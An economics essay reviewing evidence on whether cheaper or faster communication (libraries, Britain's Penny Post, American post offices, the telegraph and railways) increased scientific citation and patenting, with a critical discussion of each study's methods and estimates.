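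Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley ran a randomised trial, described in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018). They commissioned new chemistry articles for Wikipedia, published a random selection and held back the rest. The wording of later journal papers moved towards the published articles, relative to the ones held back. Because the selection was random, the difference cannot be explained by the articles following topics that were already gaining attention. Working scientists wrote these papers, so the result suggests that even readers with training and access to journals miss much of what is already in print.

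### New ideas or closer copies

A shift in wording shows that people read something, but not that they thought of anything new. Furman and colleagues addressed this by sorting patents by the words in them. If a word had appeared in American patents before but never in patents from the area around the library, its first use there probably means that someone had learned about an outside technology. The table gives the change in annual patents per 100,000 residents after a library opened. The ranges are rough calculations from the published standard errors.

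| Patents containing | Average rate | Change after opening | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word new to the area but not to American patenting | 6.5 | +1.9 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| A word that had reached the area since the opening | 0.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| A word new to American patenting | 1.7 | −0.2 | −1.0 to 0.6 |
| Only words the area already used | 9.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 to 2.4 |

Nearly 80% of the increase came from patents in the first two rows, which brought outside knowledge into the area. Patents with words new to American patenting did not increase, but the data are too noisy to conclude that libraries spread old ideas without producing new ones. An 18% rise in the third row would be only 0.3 patents, well inside the range.

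Spreading existing ideas can be valuable. The drug company Pfizer began looking for a better erythromycin-type antibiotic in 1974. By 1980 it had tested more than 2,000 compounds and was close to giving up. Its chemists then found a patent at the Patent Office from the Yugoslav firm Pliva on a molecule with the properties they wanted. They altered the molecule slightly and applied for their own patent within six months of Pliva's publication. Pfizer later licensed Pliva's patent, and the drug, Zithromax, reached sales of $2 billion a year. Pfizer's change was small and the important idea was Pliva's, but without access to the patent Pfizer would probably have dropped the project.

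Earlier publication had a similar double effect. Hegde and colleagues found that after the 1999 law, patents on nearly identical inventions became less alike, while patents on related but more distant inventions became more alike. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications. These changes are consistent with inventors seeing sooner what rivals had done, no longer duplicating it and working on something close by instead. In their theoretical model, better-informed inventors take smaller steps from existing technology, which can lead to more patents with less novelty in each.

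By the mid-1990s, inventors could search patents online, and the 2018 summary reports that libraries opened after that brought no gain. This supports the view that the documents mattered rather than the buildings. Trlifaj studied the effect of putting a different set of technical documents online. Firms need approval from the Federal Communications Commission to sell wireless products in the United States, and their applications include photographs, circuit diagrams and parts lists. Anyone could already request these files individually, but in 1998 the commission began posting them on a public website.

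For each product that used a new combination of radio frequencies, Trlifaj counted how many later products used the same combination within five years. The treated group is products from competitors, who could learn from the files, and the control group is products from the original firm, which already knew their contents. For products introduced over the following ten years, competitors' use of new technologies rose by about 113%. The effect peaked after about four years and disappeared by the eighth. Trlifaj suspects that firms adapted by hiding more. The share asking the regulator to keep some documents confidential rose from 9% in 1993 to 71% in 2003, though it was already rising before the website opened.

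This probably overstates the effect of the documents. Chinese and Taiwanese manufacturers were expanding fast in these years, and their products would count as competitors' products even if nobody there had read the files. When Trlifaj leaves out both countries, the effect is smaller but remains. When both the original firm and its competitors were American, the increase was 48%, with a p-value of 0.08.

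The outcome also measures reuse almost by definition. For example, the data include a 1998 remote control for cranes on a frequency that no earlier product had used. Within five years, three other companies released products on that frequency for similar purposes. Follow-on products rose about as much in new product categories as in the original one. Trlifaj takes this as a sign of novelty, but using someone else's radio design in a different kind of device is a modest innovation.

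The best evidence that reading leads to new ideas comes from scientists who lost access to foreign research. The First World War, and the boycott of German and other Central Powers scientists that followed, divided international science from 1914 to 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on such research from their own side. Citations to recent foreign work fell, and the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike.

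The scientists who depended on foreign work then became less productive. Schwarz and two co-authors found that they introduced fewer new scientific words, and fewer of the new words that later appeared in patents. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3%, and the most prolific lost most in absolute terms. Iaria and colleagues report in a short summary that the number of papers good enough for a Nobel nomination also fell sharply. Unlike in the patent studies, the measured loss was in new ideas. The likely reason is that these scientists were already at the frontier, so they needed to build on the newest papers.

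War service and shortages hurt both groups of scientists, so comparing the groups should remove much of the effect of those hardships. The comparison can't separate the effect of journals from that of personal contact, because the war and the boycott also cut off visits, conferences and much of the correspondence between the two sides.

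## Cheap letters: Britain's Penny Post and American post offices

Britain's postal reform of 1840 is a better test of how letters affect innovation than the wartime boycott, because the reform changed very little besides the price of a letter.

Before the reform, the Post Office charged by distance and by the sheet. One sheet cost 4 pence for up to 15 miles, 9 pence for 80 to 120 miles and 12 pence for 230 to 300 miles, and a second sheet doubled the price. The recipient usually paid. The government used its postal monopoly to raise money and had increased the rates several times to help pay for the Napoleonic Wars. In 1837 the reformer Rowland Hill published a pamphlet arguing that a low flat rate would bring in more revenue because people would send many more letters. Parliament passed an act for it in 1839, and from 10 January 1840 a letter of up to half an ounce cost one penny to anywhere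 in the United Kingdom. The price of sending three sheets from London to Edinburgh fell from 39½ pence to 2 pence. For a professor, the price fell from 10–20% of a day's pay to 1% or less.

As Hill predicted, the British posted more letters, rising from 73 million in 1839 to 151 million in 1840 and 302 million in 1849. But the Post Office's costs rose too, and its net revenue stayed below the old level, contrary to his prediction, at least for the first decade.

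Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, used the reform to study science and invention because there were few other ways to communicate over long distances. People could travel, but the telegraph only arrived in 1844 and mostly carried railway signals until the mid-1850s. Most of the extra letters were therefore new communication rather than a replacement for other kinds.

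Scientists and inventors were heavy users of the post. More than 4,900 letters survive from the physicist Michael Faraday's correspondence. In 1843 John Henslow, a Cambridge professor and Charles Darwin's mentor, recruited Suffolk farmers for joint experiments by circulating 100 copies of printed instructions, and he said the scheme depended entirely on the penny post. He was writing to Hill, so his testimony isn't neutral, but it describes a kind of research that high postage would have made impractical.

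### Who cited whom

For science, Hanlon and colleagues collected the 389 articles that authors living in Britain published between 1830 and 1849 in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal and the leading scientific journal in Britain. Authors then cited people instead of publications, printing a surname in capitals and describing the person's work, so the researchers had to work out who each "Prof." or "Mr." was and where that person lived. They found locations for 2,587 citations to living scientists, 1,251 of them to scientists in Britain. They left out citations between Londoners, who could visit each other.

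They then counted the citations between each pair of towns in the 1830s and again in the 1840s, and compared the change with the price of a letter between the two towns before the reform. Economists use the same method to study how trade falls with distance. The regression controls for how much each town cited others, and how much others cited it, in each decade, so one prolific author in Cambridge doesn't affect the result. It depends only on whether citations shifted towards places that had been expensive to write to.

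In the 1830s the elasticity of citations with respect to postage was −1.2, so a pair of towns with twice the postage of another had about 56% fewer citations. After the reform the elasticity was −0.36, and the same pair had about 22% fewer. Postage no longer differed between pairs, so the remaining gap presumably reflects other effects of distance. The elasticity changed by 0.83, or 70% of the original 1.2, so Hanlon and colleagues say that about 70% of the fall in citations associated with postage disappeared. The standard error on the 0.83 is large, and the true share could be anywhere from about a seventh to the whole.

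When the regression also controls for permanent features of each pair of towns, such as the distance between them, the estimated change grows to between 0.9 and 1.2. But that version drops pairs with no citations, leaving only 345 observations, or 198 in the strictest test.

Railways spread in the same decade and made long journeys cheaper and faster, so some of the 70% may be due to trains. The citation regressions allow for the fixed distance between two towns but not for a new railway line between them, and they include no measure of travel costs. Hanlon and colleagues address this weakness only in their work on patents.

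The results also don't show that British scientists produced more. The journal published 251 articles in the 1830s and 192 in the 1840s, and articles by authors in Britain contained about ten citations each in both decades. Cheap letters may have spread a similar number of citations more evenly around the country. Hanlon and colleagues considered testing whether towns with bigger price cuts published more articles, but there were too few articles.

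### Letter market access

British patents of the period didn't cite earlier patents, so for inventions there is no record of who learned from whom. Hanlon and colleagues instead needed a single number for how much each town had gained from the reform. They call it letter market access, and it measures how many potential correspondents a town has, counting those who are cheap to reach more heavily. In simplified form, with their estimated exponents rounded:

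letter market access of a town = the sum, over all other towns, of A ÷ (d^1.3 × c^1.5)

Here c is the postage to the other town and d is the cost of travelling there. Travel cost matters because people mostly write to people they know. A is how attractive the other town is to write to, and it rises with the town's population and its closeness to other large populations. The sum leaves out letters within a town, since people there could meet.

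The reform set c to one penny everywhere and changed nothing else in the formula, so remote towns gained the most. If all of a town's correspondents lived about 100 miles away, where a letter had cost 9 pence, its letter market access would rise 27-fold, since 9^1.5 = 27. If they all lived within 15 miles, where a letter had cost 4 pence, it would rise only 8-fold.

The exponent on postage comes from a count of the letters that 579 towns sent to London during one week in January 1838. Towns that paid more postage were also further away, so a simple comparison would mix the effects of price and distance. To separate them, Hanlon and colleagues used the jumps in the price scale. For example, a letter to London cost 9 pence from 119 miles away and 10 pence from 121 miles away. They compared towns within 2.5 kilometres of a jump and found that 1% more postage was associated with about 1.5% fewer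 letters.

Only 98 towns were that close to a jump. The standard error is 0.89, so a rough 95% range runs from slightly below zero to 3.3. The true exponent could be twice the estimate, or postage might have had almost no effect on where people sent letters. The estimate also describes only how people divided their letters between places. In the formula, postage doesn't affect a town's total number of letters, but the actual total quadrupled in ten years.

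### How large was the effect on patents?

Hanlon and colleagues assigned 7,172 English and Welsh patents from 1830–1849 to the nearest post town. Patent fees came to at least four times the average person's yearly output, which probably discouraged patents on trivial inventions. Cheap post also made it easier to deal with a distant patent office, but saving a few pence on letters is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to pay such high fees.

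They left out London because it produced far more patents than any other place and they thought cheap post would have mattered much less there. Leaving it out also avoids the problem that some patents list a London patent agent instead of the inventor. The remaining 349 towns had about 3,350 patents, less than half of the total. They averaged 3.43 patents each in the 1830s and 6.16 in the 1840s.

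A difference-in-differences comparison tests whether patents grew faster in towns where letter market access rose more. The table shows the estimated effect of an increase in access one standard deviation larger than average. The third column shows the effect relative to the average of 3.43 patents if each coefficient is a number of extra patents, which is how the 2022 paper interprets the last two rows. The fourth shows the effect if each coefficient is a proportional change, and the last gives the rough range for that interpretation.

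| Controls | Coefficient | Read as extra patents | Read as a proportional change | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 | +0.8% | +3% | −6% to +13% |
| Population, travel costs, distance to London | 0.075 | +2.2% | +8% | −1% to +18% |
| The same, comparing towns within counties | 0.114 | +3.3% | +12% | −1% to +27% |

The coefficients come from a Poisson regression, so 0.114 should be read as a proportional increase of exp(0.114) − 1, or about 12%. For the average town, that is 0.41 extra patents over the decade.

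Another coefficient from the same analysis suggests that the coefficients measure proportional changes in patents. In the version without controls, the coefficient for the 1840s as a whole is 0.591, which would mean that patents rose to exp(0.591) = 1.81 times their earlier level. The average town's patents actually rose from 3.43 to 6.16, or 1.80 times. If the coefficient were a number of patents, the average town would have gained about 0.6, but it gained 2.7.

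The citation results contain the same mistake, but there it makes the effect look too large. The paper reports that a one-standard-deviation cut in postage would add 0.25 to 0.35 citations per pair of towns, when the average pair had only 0.19 to begin with. Its coefficients imply an increase of 28% to 41%, or 0.05 to 0.08 citations per pair.

No later version corrects these figures, including the 2–3%, which is about three and a half times too small. In mid-2026 Hanlon's website still gave May 2022 as the date of the latest draft, and RePEc's index of co-author Ferdinando Monte's research lists only the 2022 working papers.

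The evidence that there was an effect is weaker than the evidence about how to interpret it. Neither the 8% nor the 12% is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and without controls there is no significant effect at all. Of the controls, population made the most difference. Remote towns gained the most from cheap letters but were probably also growing more slowly, which would hide a benefit until the regression allowed for that slower growth. This explanation is reasonable, and the controls are the obvious ones to include. But the result depends on them, and Hanlon and colleagues report no check of whether patenting in the two kinds of town followed similar trends during the 1830s.

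The estimate also depends on how they construct letter market access. Their main version leaves out districts without a post town, which held 16% of the population. When they connect those districts to the nearest post town for an extra penny, the coefficient rises from 0.114 to 0.389, which implies a gain of 48%. Estimating all the exponents in one step instead of two gives a coefficient of 0.271, or a gain of 31%. Nearly all their estimates are positive, which is mildly reassuring, and their preferred one is near the bottom of the range. Clancy summarises the finding as a larger increase in patents in more remote towns, and the data can support little more than that.

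Every town got the penny post on the same day, so the study can only compare towns that gained more from it with towns that gained less. These percentages therefore don't measure the effect on Britain as a whole. The 80% rise in patents in the average town includes the effects of other changes, such as the railways and a series of court decisions in the 1830s that favoured patent holders. The national gain could be smaller than the comparison suggests if remote towns kept inventors who would otherwise have left, or larger if well-connected towns benefited too. The comparison also leaves out London, which had roughly half the country's patents.

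### Post offices in American counties

American researchers have studied how access to a post office and the quality of its service affected patenting. In *State Capacity and American Technology*, Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016) counted the post offices in each county at 13 dates between 1804 and 1899. They tested whether counties that gained post offices went on to have more patents, allowing for population, permanent differences between counties and national trends. Their main sample has 935 counties.

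The number of post offices at the previous date didn't predict patents by itself. In a regression on the four previous dates together, the third and fourth most recent had the clearest relationship with patenting, so the link appears only after a long delay. The four coefficients sum to 0.24. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, and opening a county's first post office raises the logarithm of one plus the number of offices by 0.69. The predicted long-run change in the outcome is therefore 0.24 × 0.69 = 0.166, or about 0.18 extra patents in a county that had none.

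More than half of the observations have no patents, so Acemoglu and colleagues add one to every count. Chen and Roth's objection to that workaround applies here, but Poisson and negative binomial regressions give similar results, so adding one probably isn't creating the pattern. The size of the effect is less stable, and falls from 0.18 to 0.05 when the regressions allow counties with different levels of slavery, literacy, farming and manufacturing to follow different trends.

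Inventive places might also have attracted post offices. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by adding the number of post offices at the current and next dates, and neither was related to patenting. Post offices came before patents, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, but officials could still have opened offices where they expected growth. According to a history from 1893, the Post Office Department often opened offices in Oklahoma ahead of settlement, when it still called the counties A, B and C. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this as a sign that the network didn't simply follow demand. However, an office that opens just before the settlers arrive will predict later patents even if it does nothing to cause them. Controlling for population deals with part of this problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues say they haven't clearly established cause.

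Even if post offices did increase patenting, it isn't clear how. Acemoglu and colleagues give three possible reasons, and only the first, that post offices spread information and ideas, is about communication. The second is that they made it easier to get a patent. Inventors could mail applications for free, and the Post Office also paid to forward their models, so patents could rise without any extra inventing. This is a more serious problem for the American evidence than for the English, because patent fees in England were so high. The third is that a post office usually meant that other parts of the government were there too, including courts and secure property rights.

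Acemoglu and colleagues are mainly interested in the third reason. They use the number of post offices to measure the federal government's reach, a natural choice because postmasters made up 69% of federal civilian employees in 1816 and 79% in 1841. The study is therefore evidence that patenting increased where the American state was present, but it provides little evidence about how much of the increase came from letters.

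### Better-run post offices

A later reform changed how well post offices worked without changing the price of a letter. The Pendleton Act of 1883 barred hiring and firing some federal employees for political reasons, and it reached the post offices of different cities at different times. Aneja and Xu (2022), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this to compare over 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower costs and handled more mail per worker, and the volume of letters and newspapers grew. They also found more joint patents involving inventors and businesses from different cities.

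The joint patents are more informative about communication than a simple count would be. A more reliable post would favour partnerships with people elsewhere, but there is no obvious reason for better local government in general to do so, since it should help all inventors in a city, including those who work alone or with a neighbour. However, a rise in joint patents isn't necessarily a rise in inventing, because some of the inventors might otherwise have patented alone or with someone nearby.

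The finding has also become less prominent. The 2022 subtitle was *Postal Reform and Innovation during the Gilded Age*. By May 2023 Aneja and Xu had changed it to *Civil Service Reform and Public Sector Performance during the Gilded Age*, and the abstract no longer mentioned patents. The abstract of the 2024 *American Economic Review* version doesn't mention them either, and concentrates on delivery errors, productivity and local newspapers. Researchers often narrow a paper for publication, so this doesn't mean that the patent result was wrong, but the improvement in the postal service is much better established than any effect on invention.

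## The telegraph, and the railways built alongside it

The electric telegraph let messages travel faster than the trains and ships that carried letters. Samuel Morse opened the first American line, about 40 miles long, between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and by 1852 private companies had connected nearly every large city in the country. Over the 1840s, the usual delay before Midwestern families read news from Washington fell by about a week.

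Telegraphing was expensive. Companies charged by the word, so textile merchants used published codebooks to shorten their messages, and in the early years big-city dailies were almost the only newspapers that could afford to gather news by wire. The telegraph also carried only words. An engineer could post a drawing of a valve for a penny but had no practical way to telegraph it.

The telegraph suited short messages that quickly lost value, such as prices, orders and train movements. Most technical knowledge was less suited to it. A description of a new engine, for example, is long, usually needs a diagram and is worth almost as much a week later. On these grounds, the telegraph should have helped merchants more than inventors, and economists have found its clearest effects among merchants.

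### What the Atlantic cable did for cotton

Before 28 July 1866, news crossed the Atlantic by steamship, which usually took about ten days but could take three weeks in bad weather. The first lasting telegraph cable cut the delay to one day. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured the effect on trade in cotton, which made up more than half of American exports. New York merchants bought cotton, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it to British mills, so they had to guess what the mills would pay when the ship arrived.

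Steinwender collected daily prices and exports from newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic for the year before the cable and the year after. The papers also recorded when news arrived, so it is possible to tell what a New York merchant could have known on any given day. Steinwender found that after the cable, the average gap between New York and Liverpool prices fell by a third and its variance fell by more than 90%.

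The cotton trade was still recovering from the American Civil War, which had ended in 1865, when the cable opened. But the cable's timing was close to accidental, because engineers had been failing for ten years and merchants couldn't know that this attempt would work. Two smaller tests also support the result by showing patterns that a slow recovery from war wouldn't produce. Before the cable, the price gap narrowed when good weather brought a steamship in early, and after it, the gap widened whenever the cable temporarily broke down.

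The volume of cotton shipped responded to news from Liverpool, so faster news did more than move profits from one merchant to another. Average exports rose because merchants with old news had shipped too little when demand in Liverpool was high, and fresher news corrected that. When demand was low, merchants shipped nothing whether their news was old or new.

The loss from badly timed shipments grows with the square of the price gap. A gap that alternates between 0 and 10 cents therefore causes twice the loss of a steady 5-cent gap, even though both average 5 cents, because the average of 0² and 10² is 50 while 5² is 25. This is why about three-quarters of the measured gain came from smaller swings in the price gap and only a quarter from more trade. The total gain was 8% of the yearly value of American cotton exports, and the fall in the price gap was equivalent to abolishing a tariff of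 about 7%.

That is a large gain for one cable, but the cable raised the level of trade rather than its growth rate, and the gain required no further invention. Cotton was a little over half of American exports, so the gain, which Britain and the United States shared, was worth roughly 4% of all American exports. Steinwender's estimate leaves out slower effects. For example, the economists Gregory Clark and Robert Feenstra have proposed that the telegraph helped countries acquire each other's production techniques.

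### Yarn by wire, patterns by ship

Juhász and Steinwender (2018), in *Spinning the Web*, tested that idea with British exports of cotton textiles between 1845 and 1880. Textiles are a good test because the industry had three stages, and each stage's product was harder to describe in words than the last. Spinners made yarn, weavers turned it into plain cloth, and finishers dyed, printed or embroidered the cloth. The table shows how much more a country imported when the time needed to communicate with Britain fell. The last column applies the estimates to a fall from ten days to one, assuming they hold for so large a change.

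| Product | How merchants specified it by telegraph | Rise in imports for 1% less communication time | Implied rise when ten days become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn | By its "count", a standard number for fineness | 0.27% | 86% |
| Plain cloth | By size, weave and the yarn used | 0.13% | 35% |
| Finished cloth | They didn't, and sent samples instead | 0.03% (not statistically significant) | 7% |

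Merchants could order yarn by telegram because a number was enough to specify it, but they couldn't describe a floral print that way. In the early 1800s, British manufacturers often got orders from South America wrong because even a long letter couldn't describe a print well enough. The trade settled on sending pieces of cloth, and the telegraph did not speed up their delivery.

Countries that traded more with Britain may also have got cables sooner. Juhász and Steinwender therefore used the roughness of the sea floor as an instrument, since a rugged seabed made it harder to lay a working cable and nobody at the time could map it in detail. Rough seabeds may be associated with other coastal features that affect trade. But those features would probably have affected all three products, and the estimates differ across products in the order expected from the codebooks. An alternative explanation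 would need something that raised demand for yarn in particular, such as the growth of local weaving.

The telegraph also seems to have helped other countries adopt mechanised spinning. Yarn imports rose for up to ten years after a country was connected and then began to decline, probably because importers were starting to spin their own. By the end of the century, countries that had been on the network longer had added more mechanised spinning capacity and bought more spinning machines from Britain. Juhász and Steinwender matched the names of Bombay mill managers with lists of merchants and found that 28–46% of the managers had been merchants. Trading yarn had taught them what local weavers wanted and how the business worked.

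However, the knowledge of how to spin spread through machines and the experience of merchants, not through telegraph messages. The telegraph helped by increasing the trade that brought both. As with the translated manuals of Meiji Japan, more countries came to use techniques that Britain already had. The evidence for the spread of spinning is also weaker than the evidence on trade, and Juhász and Steinwender call the rise and fall in yarn imports suggestive.

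### Did the telegraph raise patenting?

No economist appears to have published a study designed to estimate the telegraph's effect on the number of patents in any country. Research on the telegraph covers trade, commodity and financial markets, the management of firms, protest movements and elections. *Information and Innovation*, Li's research proposal about American railways and patents, lists the telegraph among the things to add later.

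Part of the reason is that the detailed record of which American towns got a telegraph line, and when, ends in 1852. The main cities were already connected by then, so there is little time to compare connected cities with unconnected ones.

The closest thing to an estimate is a side result in *Collaboration and connectivity*, Berger and Prawitz's (2024) study of Swedish railways and joint patents, which name more than one inventor or owner. To check their railway results, they controlled for whether a municipality had one of the country's main telegraph stations within 5 kilometres of its centre. Municipalities that did were 9.4 percentage points more likely to have an inventor on a joint patent in a given decade. A railway connection added 2.6 points, and the average likelihood across all municipalities and decades was 2.4%.

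This association is only weak evidence of cause. The state presumably put its main stations in places that mattered for other reasons, and Berger and Prawitz had data only on these stations, not on the small ones that served most connected places. A joint patent may also replace one that somebody would have taken out alone. Still, joint patents made up a larger share of all patents near the main stations, so the result doesn't come only from busier places producing more patents of every kind.

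### Telegraph inventors and simultaneous science

The telegraph may have contributed more to invention as an industry than as a way to send messages. Thomson's *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?* draws on the 5,300 American patents that 250 telegraph inventors received between 1836 and 1929, and argues that the telegraph was the most important commercial forerunner of the electrical industry. Telegraph workers learned about batteries, circuits and insulation on the job, and some later used that knowledge elsewhere. Thomas Edison, for instance, was a telegraph operator before he was an inventor, and many of his early patents were for telegraph equipment.

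The other source of electrical invention in Thomson's account is science, which, like the first, did not depend on people sending telegrams. Among 212 major electrical inventors, learning outside work became increasingly common, through formal and informal education, scientific societies and publications.

The patent count has no comparison group, so it can't show how many inventions the telegraph added. People with the talent to take out 21 patents each might have invented something else if the telegraph had never existed. Thomson found in *From the Old to the New* that the railway, the reaper and the sewing machine, like the telegraph, grew out of networks of machinists, scientists and people involved in patenting. The reaper and the sewing machine aren't communication technologies, so the link between a new industry and a community of inventors isn't specific to communication.

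A few sciences, including meteorology, needed the telegraph's speed. A weather map has to show conditions over a wide area at one moment, and reports sent by post arrived after the storms had passed. The physicist Joseph Henry displayed daily weather maps based on telegraphed reports at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington in the 1850s, and Robert FitzRoy began to issue storm warnings in Britain in 1861.

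Surveyors used the telegraph to measure longitude. The difference in longitude between two places is the difference between their local times, and because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, an error of one second misplaces a point on the equator by about 460 metres. Surveyors had previously carried clocks from place to place and relied on them to keep good time. With a wire between two observatories, they could compare the clocks directly. Astronomers also used the telegraph to tell other observatories about a new comet while it was still in view.

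These cases are the best candidates for discoveries that depended on the telegraph, because cheap letters would not have been a substitute. But they are a small part of nineteenth-century science, and nobody seems to have counted the discoveries that resulted.

### Why railways confuse the picture

Telegraph companies needed a continuous strip of land for their poles, and railways and public roads already had one. Nonnenmacher points out in *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* that the telegraph in turn helped the railways to grow. A town might therefore get the telegraph and a railway within a few years of each other. If its inventors then took out more patents, the cause could be telegrams or anything that came by train, such as mail, magazines, visitors and cheap freight.

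Economists have studied railways far more than telegraphs, and they usually consider three ways a railway line could increase patenting. It could give inventors a larger market, because a better plough is worth more if a manufacturer can sell it in ten counties instead of one. It could make a town grow up around the station, where inventors could find partners, lenders and lawyers. Or it could bring inventors information sooner, which is the only one of the three that is an effect of communication.

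*Dense Enough To Be Brilliant* (Perlman, 2016), which uses about 700,000 American patents, finds that patents per head doubled in the twenty years after a railway reached a county. The rise was gradual and occurred both in counties with earlier patents and in counties without them.

Railways probably caused much less than the full doubling that followed their arrival. Perlman's main analysis compares counties by the share of their land close to a railway, canal, navigable river or port, controlling for factors such as manufacturing, literacy and farming. In 1860 a county with 13 percentage points more of its land within 1.5 miles of such transport had about 0.1 more patents per 10,000 people, or 5% of the average. Adding the controls for manufacturing and improved farmland cuts the estimate by more than half, which suggests that railways often went to counties that were already developing.

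Perlman also used an instrument, made by drawing straight lines from 14 large ports to the biggest city or county in each western state in 1830. Counties that happened to lie on the lines were more likely to get a railway. By this method, better local transport explains about 20% of the growth in patents between 1840 and 1870, compared with 2% by the ordinary method. The size of the gap is a concern, and the larger figure is very imprecise once the regression includes all the controls. The lines also follow the routes that settlers took west, so counties along them might have grown anyway. With either estimate, transport can't be the main explanation for the boom, because the most developed places led it and they already had good connections.

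### Bigger markets or faster ideas?

To measure the market that each county could reach, Perlman added up the populations of all counties and gave more weight to those that were cheap to ship goods to. The formula has the same form as the letter market access that Hanlon and colleagues used for the Penny Post, with freight costs in place of postage:

market access of a county = the sum, over all counties, of population ÷ (cost of shipping a ton there)^3.8

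Moving a ton one mile cost 23.1 cents by wagon and 0.63 cents by rail, so a new line could greatly change a county's market access. A line could also change the market access of a county it didn't pass through, if it made other places easier to reach.

If inventors were responding to bigger markets, patents should have risen with market access even where the local network stayed the same. The relationship between patents and market access was weak and did not hold up once Perlman added controls. Local transport mattered much more, and its link with patenting was stronger the closer the railway was. One sentence in Perlman's results swaps the two measures, but this looks like a slip, because Perlman identifies local transport as the one that mattered in the next sentence, the introduction and the conclusion.

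To measure how quickly information reached each county, Perlman listed about 4,000 words and phrases that were new to nineteenth-century patents, such as "vulcanized", which appeared in 1848 in a patent by Charles Goodyear on treating rubber. Perlman then scored each county on how soon its own inventors began to use them. A word used in the year it first appeared anywhere added 1 to the score, and a word used T years later added 1 ÷ (T + 1). In 1850, for example, New York City used three phrases that were six years old ("gasometer", "plastic" and "printing plate"), which together added 3/7, or 0.43.

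Railways did not raise these scores. With the controls included, the estimated effect of local transport was close to zero, though imprecise, and the effect of market access was positive but very small. The patents seem to fit this. In a sample from newly connected counties, inventors first patented machines for local crops like cotton and grain, then railway equipment such as couplers and ways to clear snow from the track. Once towns had grown, they patented medicines and furniture.

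Perlman concludes that railways increased patenting mainly by creating towns. A station could attract draughtsmen, patent lawyers and a bank, which made patents easier to obtain, so people with less important inventions began to patent them too. The number of patents would then rise by more than the number of useful ideas.

The word test could easily miss a faster flow of ordinary know-how, because its list concentrates on important technologies and a county with few patents will rarely use any of those words. But if the test is roughly right, it also counts against a big effect from the telegraph, because railways brought journals, letters and people who could explain a machine face to face, all of which carry more technical detail than a telegram.

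Li gives more weight to information. Li compares counties that got their first railway between 1840 and 1900 with counties that had a similar population but no railway, over the five years before and after the line opened. The railway counties produced more patents afterwards. Their patents were closer in wording to later ones, which Li takes as a sign of influence, but they were also closer to earlier ones and so less novel. Li's proposal gives no effect sizes.

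One of Li's tests uses the Postal Act of 1845, which cut postage on a letter from Baltimore to New York from 18.75 cents to 5 cents. Counties with railways took out more patents after the act, and Li reads this as an effect of cheaper information. The test would be weak even if the size of the increase were given, because in 1845 the railways were mostly in the Northeast, where industry was growing quickly anyway.

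Another of Li's tests suggests that railways did more than move invention around. When Li removed the neighbours of railway counties from the comparison group, the estimated effect grew. It should have shrunk if the railway counties had been drawing inventors away from them. The neighbours probably gained too, so including them in the comparison lowers the estimate.

### Swedish partners

Sweden offers a cleaner comparison than the United States because the state planned its main lines to join Stockholm to a few other cities by short routes, so the places in between got a railway more or less by chance. *Making a Market* (Andersson, Berger and Prawitz, 2023) found that a connection led to a surge in local patenting, because more people became inventors and each inventor produced more. Inventors in connected places also began to develop ideas useful outside the local economy and to sell them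 to firms along the line.

This is partly a market effect, but in the market for ideas rather than goods. An inventor who wants to sell a patent has to find possible buyers, and buyers have to learn that the patent exists. The railway enlarged markets and improved access to information at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Berger and Prawitz then asked whether railways helped inventors find partners. They used Swedish patents from 1840 to 1910, of which 2,504 were joint. A railway connection raised the chance that a municipality had an inventor on a joint patent in a given decade by 2.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Joint patents also rose as a share of all patents, so the increase didn't come only from having more inventors. New teams accounted for most of the increase, though existing teams also produced more. Berger and Prawitz calculate that railways led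 to about a third of the joint patenting in connected municipalities, or 7% of all patenting there if none of the partners would otherwise have patented alone.

Collaboration with inventors in other municipalities connected to the railway rose by 1.4 percentage points, while collaboration with inventors in unconnected ones rose by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of this difference is automatic, since the network came to include most of the places where inventors lived. Rural inventors found partners elsewhere, while urban inventors found more of them in their own town. Perlman's explanation would predict the urban result, because it depends on towns growing rather than on inventors working with distant colleagues.

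The appendix to an earlier version of Berger and Prawitz's paper weakens the case somewhat. They tested lines that planners had proposed but nobody built, since a rise in joint patents along those would mean that the planned routes ran through places that were growing anyway. They report no systematic rise, and found none along two of the three sets of proposed routes. But along the routes that a committee proposed in 1870, joint patents rose by 0.24 per municipality per decade, a statistically significant increase and more than twice the 0.10 for lines that were built. The measures that adjust for the number of inventors or patents show no significant rise.

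The second problem is that some of the people named on joint patents were owners, who might only have paid for the work. Patents listing more than one inventor were about fourteen times rarer than joint patents. They increased by about the same proportion, but the increase was not statistically significant. The extra patents also seem to have been of modest quality. Joint patents from connected municipalities were less likely than other joint patents to last the full 15 years, for which the owner had to keep paying fees. Berger and Prawitz suggest that railways partly encouraged more marginal inventors to work together.

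### Late and limited effects in Italy

Railways did much less for invention in Italy, at least for a long time. *Rails of Progress?* (Martinez, Nuvolari and Vasta, 2025) covers 97,745 patents by Italian residents between 1855 and 1936 across almost 8,000 municipalities. A new station raised patenting by 0.035 patents a year per 10,000 people. That is a 70% rise on the average of about 0.05, but only one extra patent every 29 years for a town of 10,000. The sample leaves out Milan, Turin and Genoa, which already had stations and produced many of the country's patents.

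The effect of the first wave of building, from 1861 to 1878, became noticeable only after two decades. The government had placed those lines mainly for military and political reasons, to hold a newly unified country together, so they are less likely to have simply followed economic growth. The second wave, which reached more remote places, had weaker effects.

Almost all the extra patents came from independent inventors rather than firms. Italian inventors chose how long their patents would last, from 1 to 15 years, and paid more for longer ones, so a patent's length is a rough guide to what its inventor thought the invention was worth. Patents lasting two years or less rose by 0.010 per 10,000 people, and those lasting six years or more did not rise. By subtraction, most of the increase must have been in patents of three to five years. Italy also charged low fees and didn't check whether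 an invention was new, so a rise in short patents could include a good deal of copying.

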